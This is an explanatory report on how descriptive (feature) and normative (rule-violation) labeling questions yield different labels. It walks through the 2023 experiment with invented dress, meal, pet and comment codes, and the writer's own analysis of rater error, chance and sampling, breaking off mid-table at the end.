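# Descriptive and Normative Labeling Questions and the Labels They Produce

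## What is the difference between a descriptive and a normative labeling question?

In data labeling, people answer a question about each item in a set, such as a collection of photographs or online comments. These people are called raters, annotators or labelers, and their answers are called labels. In supervised learning, a developer trains a model on the items and their labels so that it can predict the labels of items no rater has seen. What the model learns depends heavily on the question the raters answered.

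A descriptive question asks whether an item has some feature, for example, whether a comment contains obscene language. A normative question asks whether an item breaks a stated rule, such as a forum's guidelines. People may answer the two differently even if the guidelines prohibit only obscene language. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested this and found that people were less likely to report a violation than to report the features that make one. They call it a natural assumption in standard machine-learning practice that the two questions collect the same information.

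### How people make labeled data

Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, describe labels that range in complexity from yes-or-no answers to boxes drawn around objects in an image. Raters may be experts or laypeople, and developers often find them through crowdwork platforms, where people take on small paid tasks.

Raters often disagree about the same item, so a careful project collects several labels per item and then combines them, a step called aggregation. According to *Perspectives in Play* (2025), the most common method is majority voting, in which the most frequent answer becomes a hard label. For a yes-or-no question, the hard label is 1 or 0. A soft label records the share of raters who gave each answer. If 13 of 20 raters call a comment obscene, the hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.65.

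Raters sometimes disagree too much for a majority vote to produce a label. For *Analyzing Norm Violations in Live-Stream Chat* (2023), three annotators chose which rule each moderated chat event had broken. The researchers kept the rules that at least two annotators had chosen and discarded about 3% of the events because all three had given different answers.

Why do raters disagree? Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labeling as a kind of measurement, much as survey researchers treat answers to a questionnaire. In their basic model, the label that rater *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* is

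Y<sub>ijt</sub> = μ<sub>j</sub> + β<sub>j</sub> + ρ<sub>i</sub> + σ<sub>ijt</sub>

Here μ<sub>j</sub> is the item's true label, and β<sub>j</sub> is error caused by the item itself, for example by a blurred photograph. ρ<sub>i</sub> is a stable tendency of the rater, such as a lack of expertise or a strong prior opinion, and σ<sub>ijt</sub> is momentary noise from causes such as fatigue or distraction. Chew and colleagues also extend the model to subjective tasks like hate speech detection, where the "true" label may differ between raters.

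This equation leaves out the wording of the question because all the raters answer the same question. The omission matters only when a developer can choose between questions. Adding raters will average out much of the individual tendency and the momentary noise, but it won't remove the effect of a wording that pushes most people toward "yes".

### One dog, two routes to a verdict

Balagopalan and colleagues wrote a pet code for an imaginary apartment building. A dog violates the code if it is large, is badly groomed, or appears aggressive. Suppose the building's managers want software that flags violations in photographs of tenants' dogs. They need labeled photographs, which they can get in two ways.

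On the descriptive route, raters never see the code. The instructions ask them to identify some attributes of the dog, and they answer three yes-or-no questions about its size, its grooming and its apparent temper. A computer then applies if-then logic to each rater's answers: if any answer is yes, the dog is in violation as far as that rater is concerned. Three raters looking at the same scruffy, medium-sized terrier might answer like this (the answers are invented):

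| Rater | Large? | Badly groomed? | Appears aggressive? | Verdict by if-then logic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | Violation |
| B | No | No | No | No violation |
| C | No | No | Yes | Violation |

Two of the three raters gave answers that produce a violation, so the soft label for the terrier is 0.67 and the majority label is a violation. The managers would have reached the opposite result from the same nine answers if they had taken a majority vote on each feature first, because no feature received more than one yes out of three. Balagopalan and colleagues applied the if-then step to each rater's answers separately and then averaged the verdicts over 20 raters per photograph. The verdicts from the if-then step are descriptive labels.

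Normative raters first read the code, then look at the photograph and decide whether the dog violates the code. Their yes or no is the normative label. In the experiment, they then marked which of the three features justified their decision, so they too answered questions about features, but with the rule in front of them and after they had decided.

The descriptive and normative questions should logically produce the same label. A dog violates the code exactly when it has at least one of the three features, so a rater who thinks the terrier appears aggressive but complies with the code has contradicted herself.

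This argument holds even when raters disagree. If a third of people would see aggression in the terrier and the rest would see high spirits, then about a third of any large group should report the feature, and about a third of another large group from the same population should report a violation because of it. Balagopalan and colleagues likewise argue that the proportions would be equal if subjectivity were the only factor. The descriptive-normative gap is the violation rate under descriptive labels minus the rate under normative labels. By this reasoning, it should be zero, apart from chance variation.

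The argument depends on the assumption that people apply words like "large" and "aggressive" the same way whether or not their answer has consequences. It also depends on the assumption that raters apply the code exactly as written, without making exceptions or weighing one consideration against another.

Developers would benefit if all this were true. The descriptive method gives a reason for every verdict (the dog was too large), and feature labels may already exist, collected cheaply for another purpose. Feature labels are also easier to reuse. If the building drops its size limit, the managers can delete one line of logic and keep their descriptive data, but their normative verdicts will be out of date.

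### Other meanings of "descriptive"

Researchers who study labels and norms use the word "descriptive" in at least three ways, which are easy to confuse. So far in this report, it has meant that a question is about features.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) uses "descriptive" for labeling that surveys the raters' own beliefs. NLP is natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language. In descriptive annotation, raters answer questions such as "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" In prescriptive annotation, they set their own beliefs aside and follow detailed guidelines that specify one belief to apply, so they judge whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech. A researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs the personal question. A moderation team needs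 the guidelines because it has to apply one content policy to everybody.

It is tempting to treat "prescriptive" as another word for "normative", but the two distinctions cut across each other. Röttger and colleagues are concerned with whose standard the rater applies. Balagopalan and colleagues are concerned with what the rater has to decide. The pet code allows all four combinations:

| | Raters use their own understanding of the words | Guidelines fix the meaning of the words |
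|---|---|---|
| **Question about a feature** | Does this dog appear aggressive? | Bared teeth count as aggressive. Does this dog appear aggressive? |
| **Question about a violation** | The code bars aggressive dogs. Does this dog violate it? | The code bars aggressive dogs, and bared teeth count as aggressive. Does this dog violate it? |

Balagopalan and colleagues class both of Röttger's paradigms as descriptive in their own sense of the word. In their view, a rater who decides whether a post is hateful, by whatever definition, is assessing a fact about the post, not judging whether it breaches a policy. This seems right as far as the wording of the prompts goes, but when a platform's criteria for hate speech are its policy, saying that a post meets the criteria is very close to saying that it breaks the rules.

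The social psychologists Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (*A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, 1990) define a descriptive norm as what most people do and an injunctive norm as what people approve or disapprove of. The two can differ. In one of their experiments, drivers returning to a parking garage found a handbill on their windshields. When the floor was already littered, 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when the floor was clean, although general disapproval of littering was the same in both cases. Cialdini and colleagues note that people easily confuse the two kinds of norm because what people approve of is often also what they usually do.

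Labeling projects can run into the same confusion. Annotators for *NormBank* (2023), a collection of social norms, described situations in which a behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. The aim was to record regularities in social life, not ethical judgments. But the definition of "expected" covers both behavior that duty requires and behavior that is very probable, so an obligation and a habit can receive the same label. For the pet code, the descriptive question would be whether dogs like this one usually live in apartments, and a rater could truthfully answer yes about a dog that the code bars.

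From here on, a descriptive question is always a question about features, asked without the rule that uses them.

### Words that describe and judge at once

Even in this sense, few descriptive questions are purely factual, because many of the words in them carry a judgment. Philosophers say such words express "thick" concepts, a term from Bernard Williams. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, thin words like "wrong" or "permissible" evaluate something while describing very little of it. Thick words like "selfish" or "cruel" seem to both describe and evaluate. Calling an act selfish criticizes it and also reports that someone put herself ahead of others.

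The three features in the pet code differ in this respect. "Large" is vague because nobody has specified a weight, but it does not criticize the dog. Grooming is also a matter of degree, and a rater needs some standard of good grooming to judge it. "Aggressive" describes a posture or behavior and usually expresses disapproval of it. "Obscene", from the comment guidelines that Balagopalan and colleagues wrote for another part of their experiment, is even more loaded. They tried to keep their features simple by leaving out any that required specialist knowledge or guesses about a person's intentions, and they rejected "sexually provocative" as an item for a dress code. They acknowledge that the features they kept still often require subjective decisions.

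Philosophers disagree about whether the judgment in a thick word such as "lewd" is part of the word's meaning or only reflects how people normally use it. Someone who rejects traditional sexual morality may agree that a dance is an overt sexual display but decline to call it lewd. If the judgment only reflects normal use, the dance is lewd whatever she says, just as a dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. If the judgment is part of the meaning, calling the dance lewd would commit her to a condemnation she does not share. A rater is in much the same position when asked whether a friendly comment with a swear word in it contains obscene language. She can answer yes because of the word or no because she sees nothing wrong with it, and either answer is recorded as a fact about the comment.

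Real labeling instructions use many such terms. One prompt in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of large language models as labelers, explains "toxic" as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and as somewhat likely to make someone leave a discussion. A researcher could in principle check the prediction about leaving, but "rude", "disrespectful" and "unreasonable" are themselves evaluative. A labeling manual for *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (2022) uses the philosophers' distinction directly and has annotators mark both thick and thin moral language. The task in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026) was to identify evaluative language, and the instructions included an "Uncertain" option with the sample note "Not sure if it's emotion or factual description".

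There is some evidence that raters disagree over evaluative terms in particular. In the live-stream chat study, the researchers also used a lenient comparison, which counted annotators as agreeing if they had chosen at least one of the same rules. Of the remaining disagreements, 92% were cases in which one or two annotators saw a breach of the "Incivility" rule and the others did not. This is weak evidence at best, since incivility may also have been one of the violations annotators marked most often.

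A feature question still leaves some judgment to the rater, who must interpret words like "aggressive" or "obscene" before any if-then logic applies.

### Why a preference is neither

Much of the human data used to build AI assistants comes from a different question: "Which of these do you prefer?" Typically, a rater sees a language model's two answers to the same request and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people favor.

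In a preference question, a rater says which option she prefers, without being given a feature to look for or a rule to apply. For example, she might see photographs of two dogs and say which she would rather have next door. She may pick the calmer of two dogs that both break the building's pet code, or she may pick a gentle Great Dane, which the code bars for its size, over a small terrier that the code allows. Her choice ranks the dogs, but the managers cannot tell from it whether the code allows either one.

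When two raters disagree about whether a dog violates the code, at least one of them has arguably misread the dog or the code. Two raters who would like different neighbors have not made a mistake, and there may be no correct answer for a majority vote to recover. Bachmann and colleagues use social choice theory, the study of voting and other collective decisions, to look for a defensible compromise among conflicting preferences. The boundary between the two kinds of question is less clear when raters compare by a rule, such as when they must say which of two answers better follows a written safety policy.

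## What did the 2023 experiment on facts and rules find?

Balagopalan and colleagues tested four sets of rules. In all four, the descriptive labels contained more violations than the normative labels, so the normative raters were more lenient. The gap was fairly small for photographs of clothing and for online comments, and much larger for school meals and dogs.

According to MIT News' *Study*, an article from May 2023, the experiment grew out of a project on how a model can justify its predictions. While collecting data for that project, the researchers were surprised to notice that people sometimes labeled the same data differently depending on whether the question was descriptive or normative. They set up a larger study to examine this, and the results appeared in the journal *Science Advances* the same month as the article.

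### Four invented codes

The pet code was one of four codes that the researchers wrote for the experiment. They took the features from real dress codes, school meal policies, building pet policies and forum guidelines. Each code has three features, any one of which is a violation.

| Setting | Features that break the code | Source of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Clothing (office or school) | High skin exposure; text, graphics or images on the clothes; short shorts or a short skirt | Two collections of clothing photographs, with faces blurred |
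| School meals | High sugar content; a significant amount of fried food; less than a full serving of fruit and vegetables | Mostly three collections of food photographs |
| Apartment pets | Large size; poor grooming; aggressive appearance | Two collections of pet photographs |
| Forum comments | Negative remarks about race, gender, religion or other sensitive characteristics; threats; obscene language | CivilComments, a public collection of online comments |

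Some of these features are harder to see than others. A rater can look for writing on a T-shirt but has to infer sugar from the kind of food in a photograph. The researchers expected raters to disagree about the vaguer features.

Each setting had 2,000 items. The researchers looked through large samples and kept items in which at least one of the three features could arguably be present. They also added photographs of breakfast cereal because the food collections contained too few sugary meals. This is a sensible way to look for a difference between two questions, but because the items were not chosen at random, the gap on ordinary forum comments or lunches could be larger or smaller than the measured gap.

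### How the researchers collected the labels

Between May 2020 and July 2022, the researchers recruited 3,373 raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdwork platform. All the raters lived in the United States or Canada and had an approval rating above 98% on the platform. Attention checks in each batch of work helped catch careless raters. If someone failed a check, the researchers rejected the work and gave the items to another person.

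Twenty people labeled each item in the descriptive condition, and another 20 did so in the normative condition. This gave 40,000 verdicts per condition in each setting, or 320,000 across the four settings. Many large datasets have only a handful of labels per item, too few to show how much people disagree about it. The labels cost about $23,800 before tax. The researchers aimed to pay at least $12 an hour and paid slightly more for the normative task because it took longer. The extra time was probably due to raters having to read a code and answer four yes-or-no questions instead of three.

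Each participant labeled a given setting in only one condition. For example, the researchers blocked anyone who had done some work in the normative pet condition from the other pet conditions. Someone who answered both kinds of question might have remembered their earlier answers and tried to be consistent, which would have hidden the effect. But with different people in each condition, the groups might differ in ways unrelated to the question. The researchers checked for this using age and gender, which they had for only some participants, and found that the condition still affected the labels after they controlled for both.

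### Descriptive labels gave more violations

Each item had two soft labels, one from each condition. Balagopalan and colleagues compared them in two ways that are easy to confuse.

Suppose that 18 of the 20 descriptive raters gave answers that put a Great Dane in violation, and that 12 of the 20 normative raters said it violated the code. The difference is 30 percentage points. For a poodle, the numbers are 4 and 6, so the difference is minus 10 points because the normative raters were harsher. The mean difference for the two dogs is 10 points. The mean absolute difference, which ignores the direction, is 20 points. (These numbers are invented.)

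The mean difference, called the descriptive-normative gap, was positive in every setting. It was less than 8 points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. The mean absolute difference was about 10 points for clothing and comments and about 20 points for meals and pets, though MIT News reports the absolute range as 8 to 20 percent.

The two measures would have been equal if the groups had differed in the same direction on every item. They were not equal for clothing and comments, so the normative raters must have been harsher on some of those items, as with the poodle. With only 20 raters per group, chance alone would produce some of these reversals.

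Balagopalan and colleagues used two statistical tests on these averages. The Kruskal-Wallis test estimates how likely differences this large would be if both sets of labels came from the same distribution. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the two labels for each item and checks whether the differences tend to go in one direction. Both gave a probability below 0.0001 in all four settings. With 2,000 items per setting, even a trivial difference could be statistically significant, so the size of the gap in percentage points is more informative than the probabilities.

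Raters reported 11 of the 12 individual features across the four codes more often in the descriptive condition. Scientific American's *Algorithms Are Making Important Decisions. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* gives an example from the comment setting, where raters were more likely to say that a text contained negative remarks about race, religion and the like than to say that it broke a rule against such remarks.

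A normative rater could be lenient in two ways. She could agree that a terrier looks aggressive and still judge that it complies with the code, or she could decline to call it aggressive. The feature answers suggest that the second happened often, but they are not conclusive. Normative raters marked the features as reasons for a verdict they had just given, and someone who has said that the terrier complies has little reason to then report that it looks aggressive.

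### Which items received different labels

An average gap of 15 points could come from small shifts in nearly every item or large shifts in a minority of them, so the researchers tested each item separately. They used Boschloo's exact test, which is designed to compare yes-or-no answers from two small groups. If 12 of 20 descriptive raters judge a meal to be in violation, the difference is statistically significant when 4 of 20 normative raters agree, but not when 9 do.

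By this measure, 37.8% of the meals, or roughly 750 of the 2,000, received significantly different labels in the two conditions. Only 3.5% of the comments did, which chance alone could produce at the researchers' 5% threshold. The figures for clothing and pets fell in between.

Many items were unlikely to show a difference between the two conditions. Hardly anyone would say that a person in full-length trousers, a buttoned-up shirt and a suit jacket breaks the dress code, whichever question they answer. Balagopalan and colleagues expected the conditions to differ on contentious items, which they defined as those with at least 20% disagreement among the descriptive labels. A photograph would be contentious if, for example, 15 descriptive raters labeled it a violation and five did not.

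Most of the results followed this pattern. Among contentious meals, 63.3% received significantly different labels, the highest figure in any setting. Comments were an exception. Labels differed significantly for 4.9% of uncontentious comments but only 3.5% of all comments, so the figure for contentious comments must have been lower still. The percentages for comments are all close to what chance could produce, so they are weak evidence of which items are most affected.

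The researchers also grouped items by descriptive label and looked at the normative labels within each group. In the meal, pet and comment settings, the median normative label was often lower than the descriptive label. They do not list clothing among these settings, which suggests that the gap for clothing was less uniform.

Differences like these can change moderation decisions. Software that moderates a forum must either remove a comment or leave it up, so a developer has to choose what share of raters' labels must indicate a violation before the comment is removed. Suppose the labels of 55% of descriptive raters and 40% of normative raters indicate a violation. At a threshold of 50%, the software removes the comment only under the descriptive labels. At 30% it removes the comment under both sets of labels, and at 60% under neither. Balagopalan and colleagues tried a range of plausible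 thresholds and found that the difference between the two conditions persisted, so a developer can't eliminate it just by choosing another threshold.

### Checks on other explanations

The normative raters had more information than the descriptive raters. For example, they knew that the clothes were for an office or school, and an outfit that seems revealing at work might seem unremarkable at a party. Perhaps the two groups gave different answers only because they imagined different settings.

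To test this, the researchers added a third condition, in which another set of raters answered the same feature questions as the descriptive group but read instructions that included the purpose of the answers. For clothing, the purpose was to evaluate whether the clothes "could be worn in an office or school setting". For meals, it was whether the food was "healthy and wholesome"; for pets, whether the dog "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces"; and for comments, whether the text was "respectful". The raters still did not see the code.

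Even with the extra context, the descriptive labels still differed significantly from the normative ones on average, so missing context does not explain the gap. As many as half of the contentious items in a setting still received significantly different labels. For meals and pets, the extra context made no significant difference to the descriptive labels. In the comment setting, it moved them further from the normative ones, and the share of comments with a significant difference rose from about 4% to 10%. This may be because a question about respect makes people think of many faults that the forum's guidelines do not mention.

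This check shows that ignorance of the setting can't be the whole explanation. It doesn't show which of the remaining differences between the conditions is responsible, because the normative raters also knew the exact rule, knew that someone might be found to have broken it, and had to decide themselves whether it had been broken.

Another possible explanation is the word "violation". Tversky and Kahneman showed that people choose differently when the same gamble is presented as a loss or as a gain. Raters might similarly avoid an accusing word like "violation" but be willing to say that a dog fails to comply. The researchers therefore ran a version of the normative task that asked about compliance, and the labels did not differ significantly from the originals. This counts against the idea that the negative wording made normative raters lenient. It also suggests that they were not simply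 favoring "yes" or "no", since a "yes" means opposite things in the two versions. The descriptive questions were not reversed in this way, so a "yes" to them always counted toward a violation.

The order of the questions could also have made a difference. In a 1970 study, Simon and Mahan found that jurors were less likely to find a defendant guilty if, before deliberating, they had first estimated the likelihood that the defendant had committed the act. Later experiments by Holyoak and colleagues showed that as people move toward a verdict, their view of the facts shifts to support it. Normative raters in the main experiment gave their verdict before their reasons, so their view of the facts might have shifted in a similar way.

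Balagopalan and colleagues found no significant difference between verdicts that raters gave before assessing the features and verdicts they gave afterward, so the order of the questions does not seem to explain the gap. Going through the features one at a time, as descriptive raters did, was apparently not enough to make people harsher, because normative raters who did so with the code in front of them gave much the same verdicts as those who did not. Balagopalan and colleagues also point out that their task was much simpler than a trial, since raters applied a short rule to one item on a single screen, without deliberating and without waiting between the verdict and the reasons.

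Both the wording check and the order check used a subsample of the items, which the researchers describe as representative. The checks show that wording and order are unlikely to be the main cause, but they could still have some effect, because a real difference is easier to miss in a smaller sample.

Prejudice is also an unlikely cause, because the gap was largest for meals and dogs. If raters had been protecting or punishing particular groups of people, it should have been largest for photographs of people and for comments about them.

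In the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *New research on training decision-making AI reveals insights into normative judgments*, law student Alexander Bernier concludes from the experiment that reasoning about norms is "qualitatively different" from reasoning about facts. The checks rule out several simpler explanations, but they don't establish this conclusion because none of them measured how raters reasoned. Balagopalan told MIT News that the team "didn't explicitly test why this happens", and the paper offers only a hypothesis, that raters give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone.

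### Models that learned from the labels

The researchers then trained models on the two sets of labels to see whether the difference carried over to the models. They suspected that developers often use feature labels to build software that judges violations, but they could find only a few examples because developers disclose little about how they obtain labels. These included software to check clothing on construction sites, detect toxic comments and supervise online exams.

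The researchers used ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2016, for the photographs and ALBERT, a compact language model from 2020, for the comments. These models are small by today's standards, and they learn a rule only through labeled examples. Researchers now also study automated moderation with models that process both images and text. For *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a benchmark for such models, annotators split written policies into individual rules and recorded how the rules interact, such as when one overrides another. The results for ResNet-50 and ALBERT show what happens when a model learns from one kind of label and people judge it by the other. They don't show how a modern model would behave if it were given the pet code as a written instruction.

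The procedure was the same in each setting:

1. The researchers started with a model that had already learned from a large general dataset, which was ImageNet for the photographs and CivilComments for the comments.
2. They trained one version on the descriptive labels and another on the normative labels. Each version learned to predict four things about an item: whether it violated the code and whether it had each of the three features.
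3. They used about 60% of the data for training and 10% for choosing settings such as the learning rate. They kept every rater's label during training instead of taking a majority vote, so a model could see the same dog labeled both ways.
4. They tested both versions on the remaining 30% of the data, using the normative labels as the correct answers.

The last step determines what counts as an error. A false positive here is an item that the model flags but people who have read the code would pass. Balagopalan and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that such a system is meant to reproduce human judgments about violations. A building manager who trusted the feature reports more than the verdicts could instead use the descriptive labels as the correct answers, and would then conclude that the normative model flags too few dogs.

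In all four settings, the models trained on descriptive labels had lower accuracy and a higher false-positive rate than the models trained on normative labels. They did even worse on items that the normative raters disagreed about. The results for comments varied a lot between training runs, and some of the accuracy differences were significant under one statistical test but not another. In a larger existing dataset of comments, the researchers again found that training on descriptive labels led to more predicted violations.

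None of this required the models to misunderstand anything. They had more violations in their training data, so they predicted more violations.

The researchers found that switching from normative to descriptive labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20 to 40% of the training labels or removing 50 to 95% of the data. These figures are so high partly because the models coped well with corrupted and missing data. With 20 labels for every item, a model can lose many of them and still learn roughly where people draw the line. Random errors also tend to cancel out over many examples, whereas the descriptive labels erred mostly in one direction, so collecting more of them would not correct the error if the aim was to predict normative verdicts.

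The choice of labels also seemed to matter more than the choice of model. On the comments, replacing ALBERT with BERT, a larger language model, improved accuracy by 2.12% when both were trained on descriptive labels. Keeping ALBERT but training it on normative labels improved accuracy by 5.54%. This is the weakest of the comparisons because the researchers found no statistically significant difference after correcting for multiple tests, and which of the two models did better depended on the random starting values used in training.

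The researchers also checked whether the extra violations fell evenly on different groups. The descriptive and normative models' predicted violation rates differed by 13.48% for comments that mentioned men and 14.55% for comments that mentioned women. The researchers call this analysis preliminary, and a difference of about one point in a single setting is weak evidence that the choice of question harms one group more than another.

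MIT News suggests that the same problem could lead to higher bail or longer sentences if courts used a descriptively trained model to predict whether someone will reoffend. The experiment did not test this. Its raters were crowdworkers applying short, invented codes, and reoffending is a future event to be predicted, not a feature a rater can look for in a photograph. The researchers told MIT News that they wanted to run a similar study with experts such as doctors and lawyers to see whether the same disparity appears.

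## How much of the measured gap comes from the method?

The descriptive-normative gap may reflect how people think about rules, but some of it could come from how Balagopalan and colleagues combined the answers, recruited the raters and chose the items. The method is unlikely to explain the whole gap for meals and pets, but it might for comments. The calculations below, which are not from the paper, apply basic probability to its published figures, or to assumed figures where it gives none.

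### Three chances to say yes

A descriptive rater answers three questions about each dog, and a yes to any of them puts the dog in violation, while a normative rater gives only one verdict. If raters sometimes say yes by mistake, perhaps through haste or a misclick, the descriptive questions are more likely to produce a mistaken violation.

Suppose a dog has none of the three features, and each question has the same chance *e* of a mistaken yes, independent of the others. A descriptive rater clears the dog only if she gets all three questions right, so the chance of a mistaken violation is

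1 − (1 − *e*)³

| Chance of a mistaken yes per question | Mistaken violations, one verdict | Mistaken violations, any of three features | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5.9% | 3.9 points |
| 5% | 5% | 14.3% | 9.3 points |
| 10% | 10% | 27.1% | 17.1 points |

At an error rate of 10%, the gap is about as large as the one the researchers measured for pets, although nobody in this example thinks differently about rules.

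Mistaken noes do not cancel this out. If a dog is large but otherwise fine, a descriptive rater who misses its size may still mistakenly mark it as badly groomed. With a 10% error rate in both directions, about 92% of descriptive raters would put the dog in violation, compared with 90% of normative raters.

However, the researchers picked items in which a feature was arguably present, so most of the dogs were not clear cases like these. Suppose that half the raters in each condition think a dog looks aggressive, and that descriptive raters may also mistakenly say yes when asked about its size or grooming. The gap is then about 5 points at an error rate of 5%, and about 10 points at 10%. Errors at these rates could produce the whole gap for comments, which was below 8 points. The gaps of 15 to 20 points for meals and pets would require descriptive raters to say yes by mistake to 16 to 23%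 of the questions, which seems high for people who had to pass attention checks.

The calculation assumes that a normative rater makes a single judgment about the dog. If she considers size, grooming and temper separately before she answers, she also has three chances to make a mistake, and this source of the gap shrinks or disappears. The gap also shrinks if mistakes tend to occur together, because a careless rater who says yes to all three questions adds only one violation.

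### Evidence from the separate features

The feature answers are the best evidence against this explanation. As Balagopalan and colleagues found, descriptive raters reported 11 of the 12 individual features more often than normative raters did. Errors cannot add up within a single question. If adding up were the only cause of the gap, each feature would be about equally likely to come out higher in either condition, and the chance of 11 or more coming out higher in the descriptive condition would be about 0.3%. (The real chance is somewhat greater, because the same raters answered all three questions in a setting.)

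This evidence is weaker than it looks, because normative raters marked the features as reasons for a verdict they had just given. Raters who had cleared a dog had little reason to mark anything, and a rater who had failed a dog for its size may not have bothered to mark its matted coat too, although the instructions asked for all the reasons. The researchers' check on question order doesn't rule this out, because it compared verdicts and not feature answers.

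A more useful figure would be the violation rate produced by applying the if-then logic to the normative raters' own feature answers, but the paper's main text does not report it. If that rate were well above the rate in their verdicts, many of these raters must have reported a feature and still judged that the item was not a violation. If the two rates matched, the raters were at least consistent, though they may have chosen their feature answers to fit their verdicts. The most informative raters would be those who assessed the features first, since they had no verdict to justify yet.

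The any-of-three rule also magnifies real differences between the conditions. Suppose descriptive raters report each feature 20% of the time and normative raters 15% of the time. If the features are independent, 48.8% of descriptive raters and 38.6% of normative raters will report at least one. The 5-point difference per feature becomes a gap of about 10 points, which overstates how much people change their answer to any one question.

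### How far two groups of 20 differ by chance

Even if the question made no difference, two groups of 20 people would rarely split in exactly the same way. If 20% of people would call a comment a violation under either question, the share of violation labels will differ between the two groups by about 10 percentage points on average, ignoring direction. The expected difference is about 5 points if 5% of people would call it a violation, and about 12.5 points if 50% would.

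The mean absolute difference for clothing and comments was also about 10 points, close to what chance alone could produce. The 8 percent at the lower end of the range in MIT News is also close to that level. The 20-point differences for meals and pets are well above it.

The signed gap is the better figure because chance differences in opposite directions cancel out. If every item had a fresh set of raters, chance would typically move the average over 2,000 items by only about 0.3 points.

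The same raters labeled many items. In the comment setting, 268 people gave the 40,000 descriptive verdicts and 258 people gave the 40,000 normative ones, or about 150 verdicts each, so one harsh rater could push many comments toward a violation label. If individual raters' violation rates have a standard deviation of 15 points, the averages of two groups this size would typically differ by about 1.3 points by chance alone, and by more if a few people gave many of the verdicts. That difference is far too small to explain the gap for meals or pets, but it matters more for a gap below 8 points. The two main statistical tests treat each item as independent evidence, so their very small p-values overstate the certainty of the result.

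Careless errors may also make some clear cases look contentious. If raters mistakenly said yes to 10% of the questions about a small, clean, friendly dog, about 27% of them would put it in violation, which is above the 20% threshold for disagreement. The high share of contentious meals with significantly different labels could therefore reflect accumulated errors, a difference in judgment, or both.

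### Why the comment result is weaker

Of the four settings, the comments are closest to AI safety data, where raters mostly judge text, but they also provide the weakest evidence. The share of comments with significantly different labels was 3.5%, no more than chance could produce, so it does not show that people judged any particular comment differently because of the question.

The average difference can be real even if it is too small to detect in a single comment. Suppose the true violation rate for a comment is 20% under one question and 25% under the other, a difference of one vote in 20. Detecting that difference in a single comment with 80% probability would take about 1,100 raters per group. Over 2,000 comments, many one-vote differences in the same direction produce a clear average difference.

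A small average difference can have other causes, though. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, randomly assigned 917 raters to five versions of a task. Every version asked whether tweets contained hate speech and whether they contained offensive language. The definitions were the same and only the layout differed. One version put both labels on a single screen and let raters select all that applied. Two versions used a separate screen for each question, in either order. In the other two, raters answered one question for all their tweets before answering the other.

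Across the five versions, the share of offensive labels ranged from 51.6% to 59.0%, and the share of hate speech labels from 26.8% to 33.5%. The single-screen version had the lowest share of both. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed these ratings in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* and found standard deviations of 2.7 to 3.3 points across the versions. With that spread, two versions picked at random would typically differ by about 4 to 5 points.

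Layout alone could therefore produce a gap as large as the one for comments. A gap of 15 to 20 points is well outside this range, although layout may not affect labels for photographs of dogs in the same way as labels for tweets.

The 2023 conditions differed in layout, since normative raters answered four questions per item and descriptive raters answered three. Kern and colleagues note that people sometimes give incorrect answers to make a survey less work. A normative rater could answer no to all four questions, but if she reported a violation, she also had to work out which features justified it. If some raters answered no to avoid that work, the normative labels would look more lenient than people's actual judgments. Asking about compliance instead of violation would not have solved this problem, because a rater who found that a dog failed to comply would still have needed a reason.

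### The raters and the items

Kern and colleagues assigned their raters to conditions at random. Balagopalan and colleagues released each condition's batches of work one after another, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk took whichever jobs they wanted. The researchers argue that there was no risk of selection bias because they could not see who the workers were. This rules out favoritism by the researchers, but workers could still choose which condition to join. The longer, slightly better-paid normative task may have attracted more patient people, who would also make fewer careless errors.

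Some evidence suggests that the groups differed. Among clothing raters who stated their gender, 56% of the descriptive group were women, compared with 40% of the normative group. The researchers controlled for age and gender, but fewer than half of the clothing raters in each condition had stated their gender, and patience and carefulness are harder to control for.

All the raters also came from a single platform, and the researchers acknowledge that such raters may vary less than people in general.

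The measured gap also depends on which comments are labeled. Suppose the gap is 15 points for comments that arguably break a rule and zero for all others. On a forum where one comment in ten is arguable, the average gap would be only 1.5 points. A gap caused by added-up errors would not shrink like this, because raters can also mistakenly say yes about harmless comments. With an error rate of 10%, that gap would be larger for harmless comments than for arguable ones. A random sample of ordinary comments would help distinguish the two explanations.

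### The test set favored one kind of model

The researchers tested every model on normative labels, which favored the models trained on them. Suppose the majority verdict differs between the two conditions for 10% of meals. A model that reproduced the descriptive verdicts perfectly would score 90% on the normative test, and a perfect normative model would score 90% on a descriptive test. The descriptive models' lower accuracy is evidence that the labels differ, but not independent evidence that normative labels are better.

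Kern and colleagues trained BERT models on the labels from each of their five versions and tested every model on all five sets. The models did not perform better on labels from their own version. Differences of up to 7 points between sets of labels may be too small, compared with the ordinary disagreement among raters, to produce such an advantage. That explanation would fit the 2023 results for comments, where the gap was small and the accuracy differences were unstable.

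### An experiment that would separate the causes

The gap for meals and pets is hard to attribute to the method alone. It is much larger than we would expect from chance or layout, and raters would have to make a great many mistakes to produce it. There are at least two possible causes besides error: people may apply words like "aggressive" more strictly once they know the rule, or they may notice the feature but hesitate to say the rule was broken.

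Codes with a single feature would provide the simplest test. One group of raters would answer "Is this dog large?" and another would read a code that bars only large dogs and decide whether the dog violates it. Each rater gives one answer, so errors cannot add up on one side. Another group could answer three feature questions with the full pet code in front of them but give no verdict, leaving a computer to apply the if-then logic. The possible causes predict different results:

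| Main cause of the gap | Code with one feature | Three feature questions with the code visible, no verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken yeses add up | Almost no gap | As harsh as the descriptive labels |
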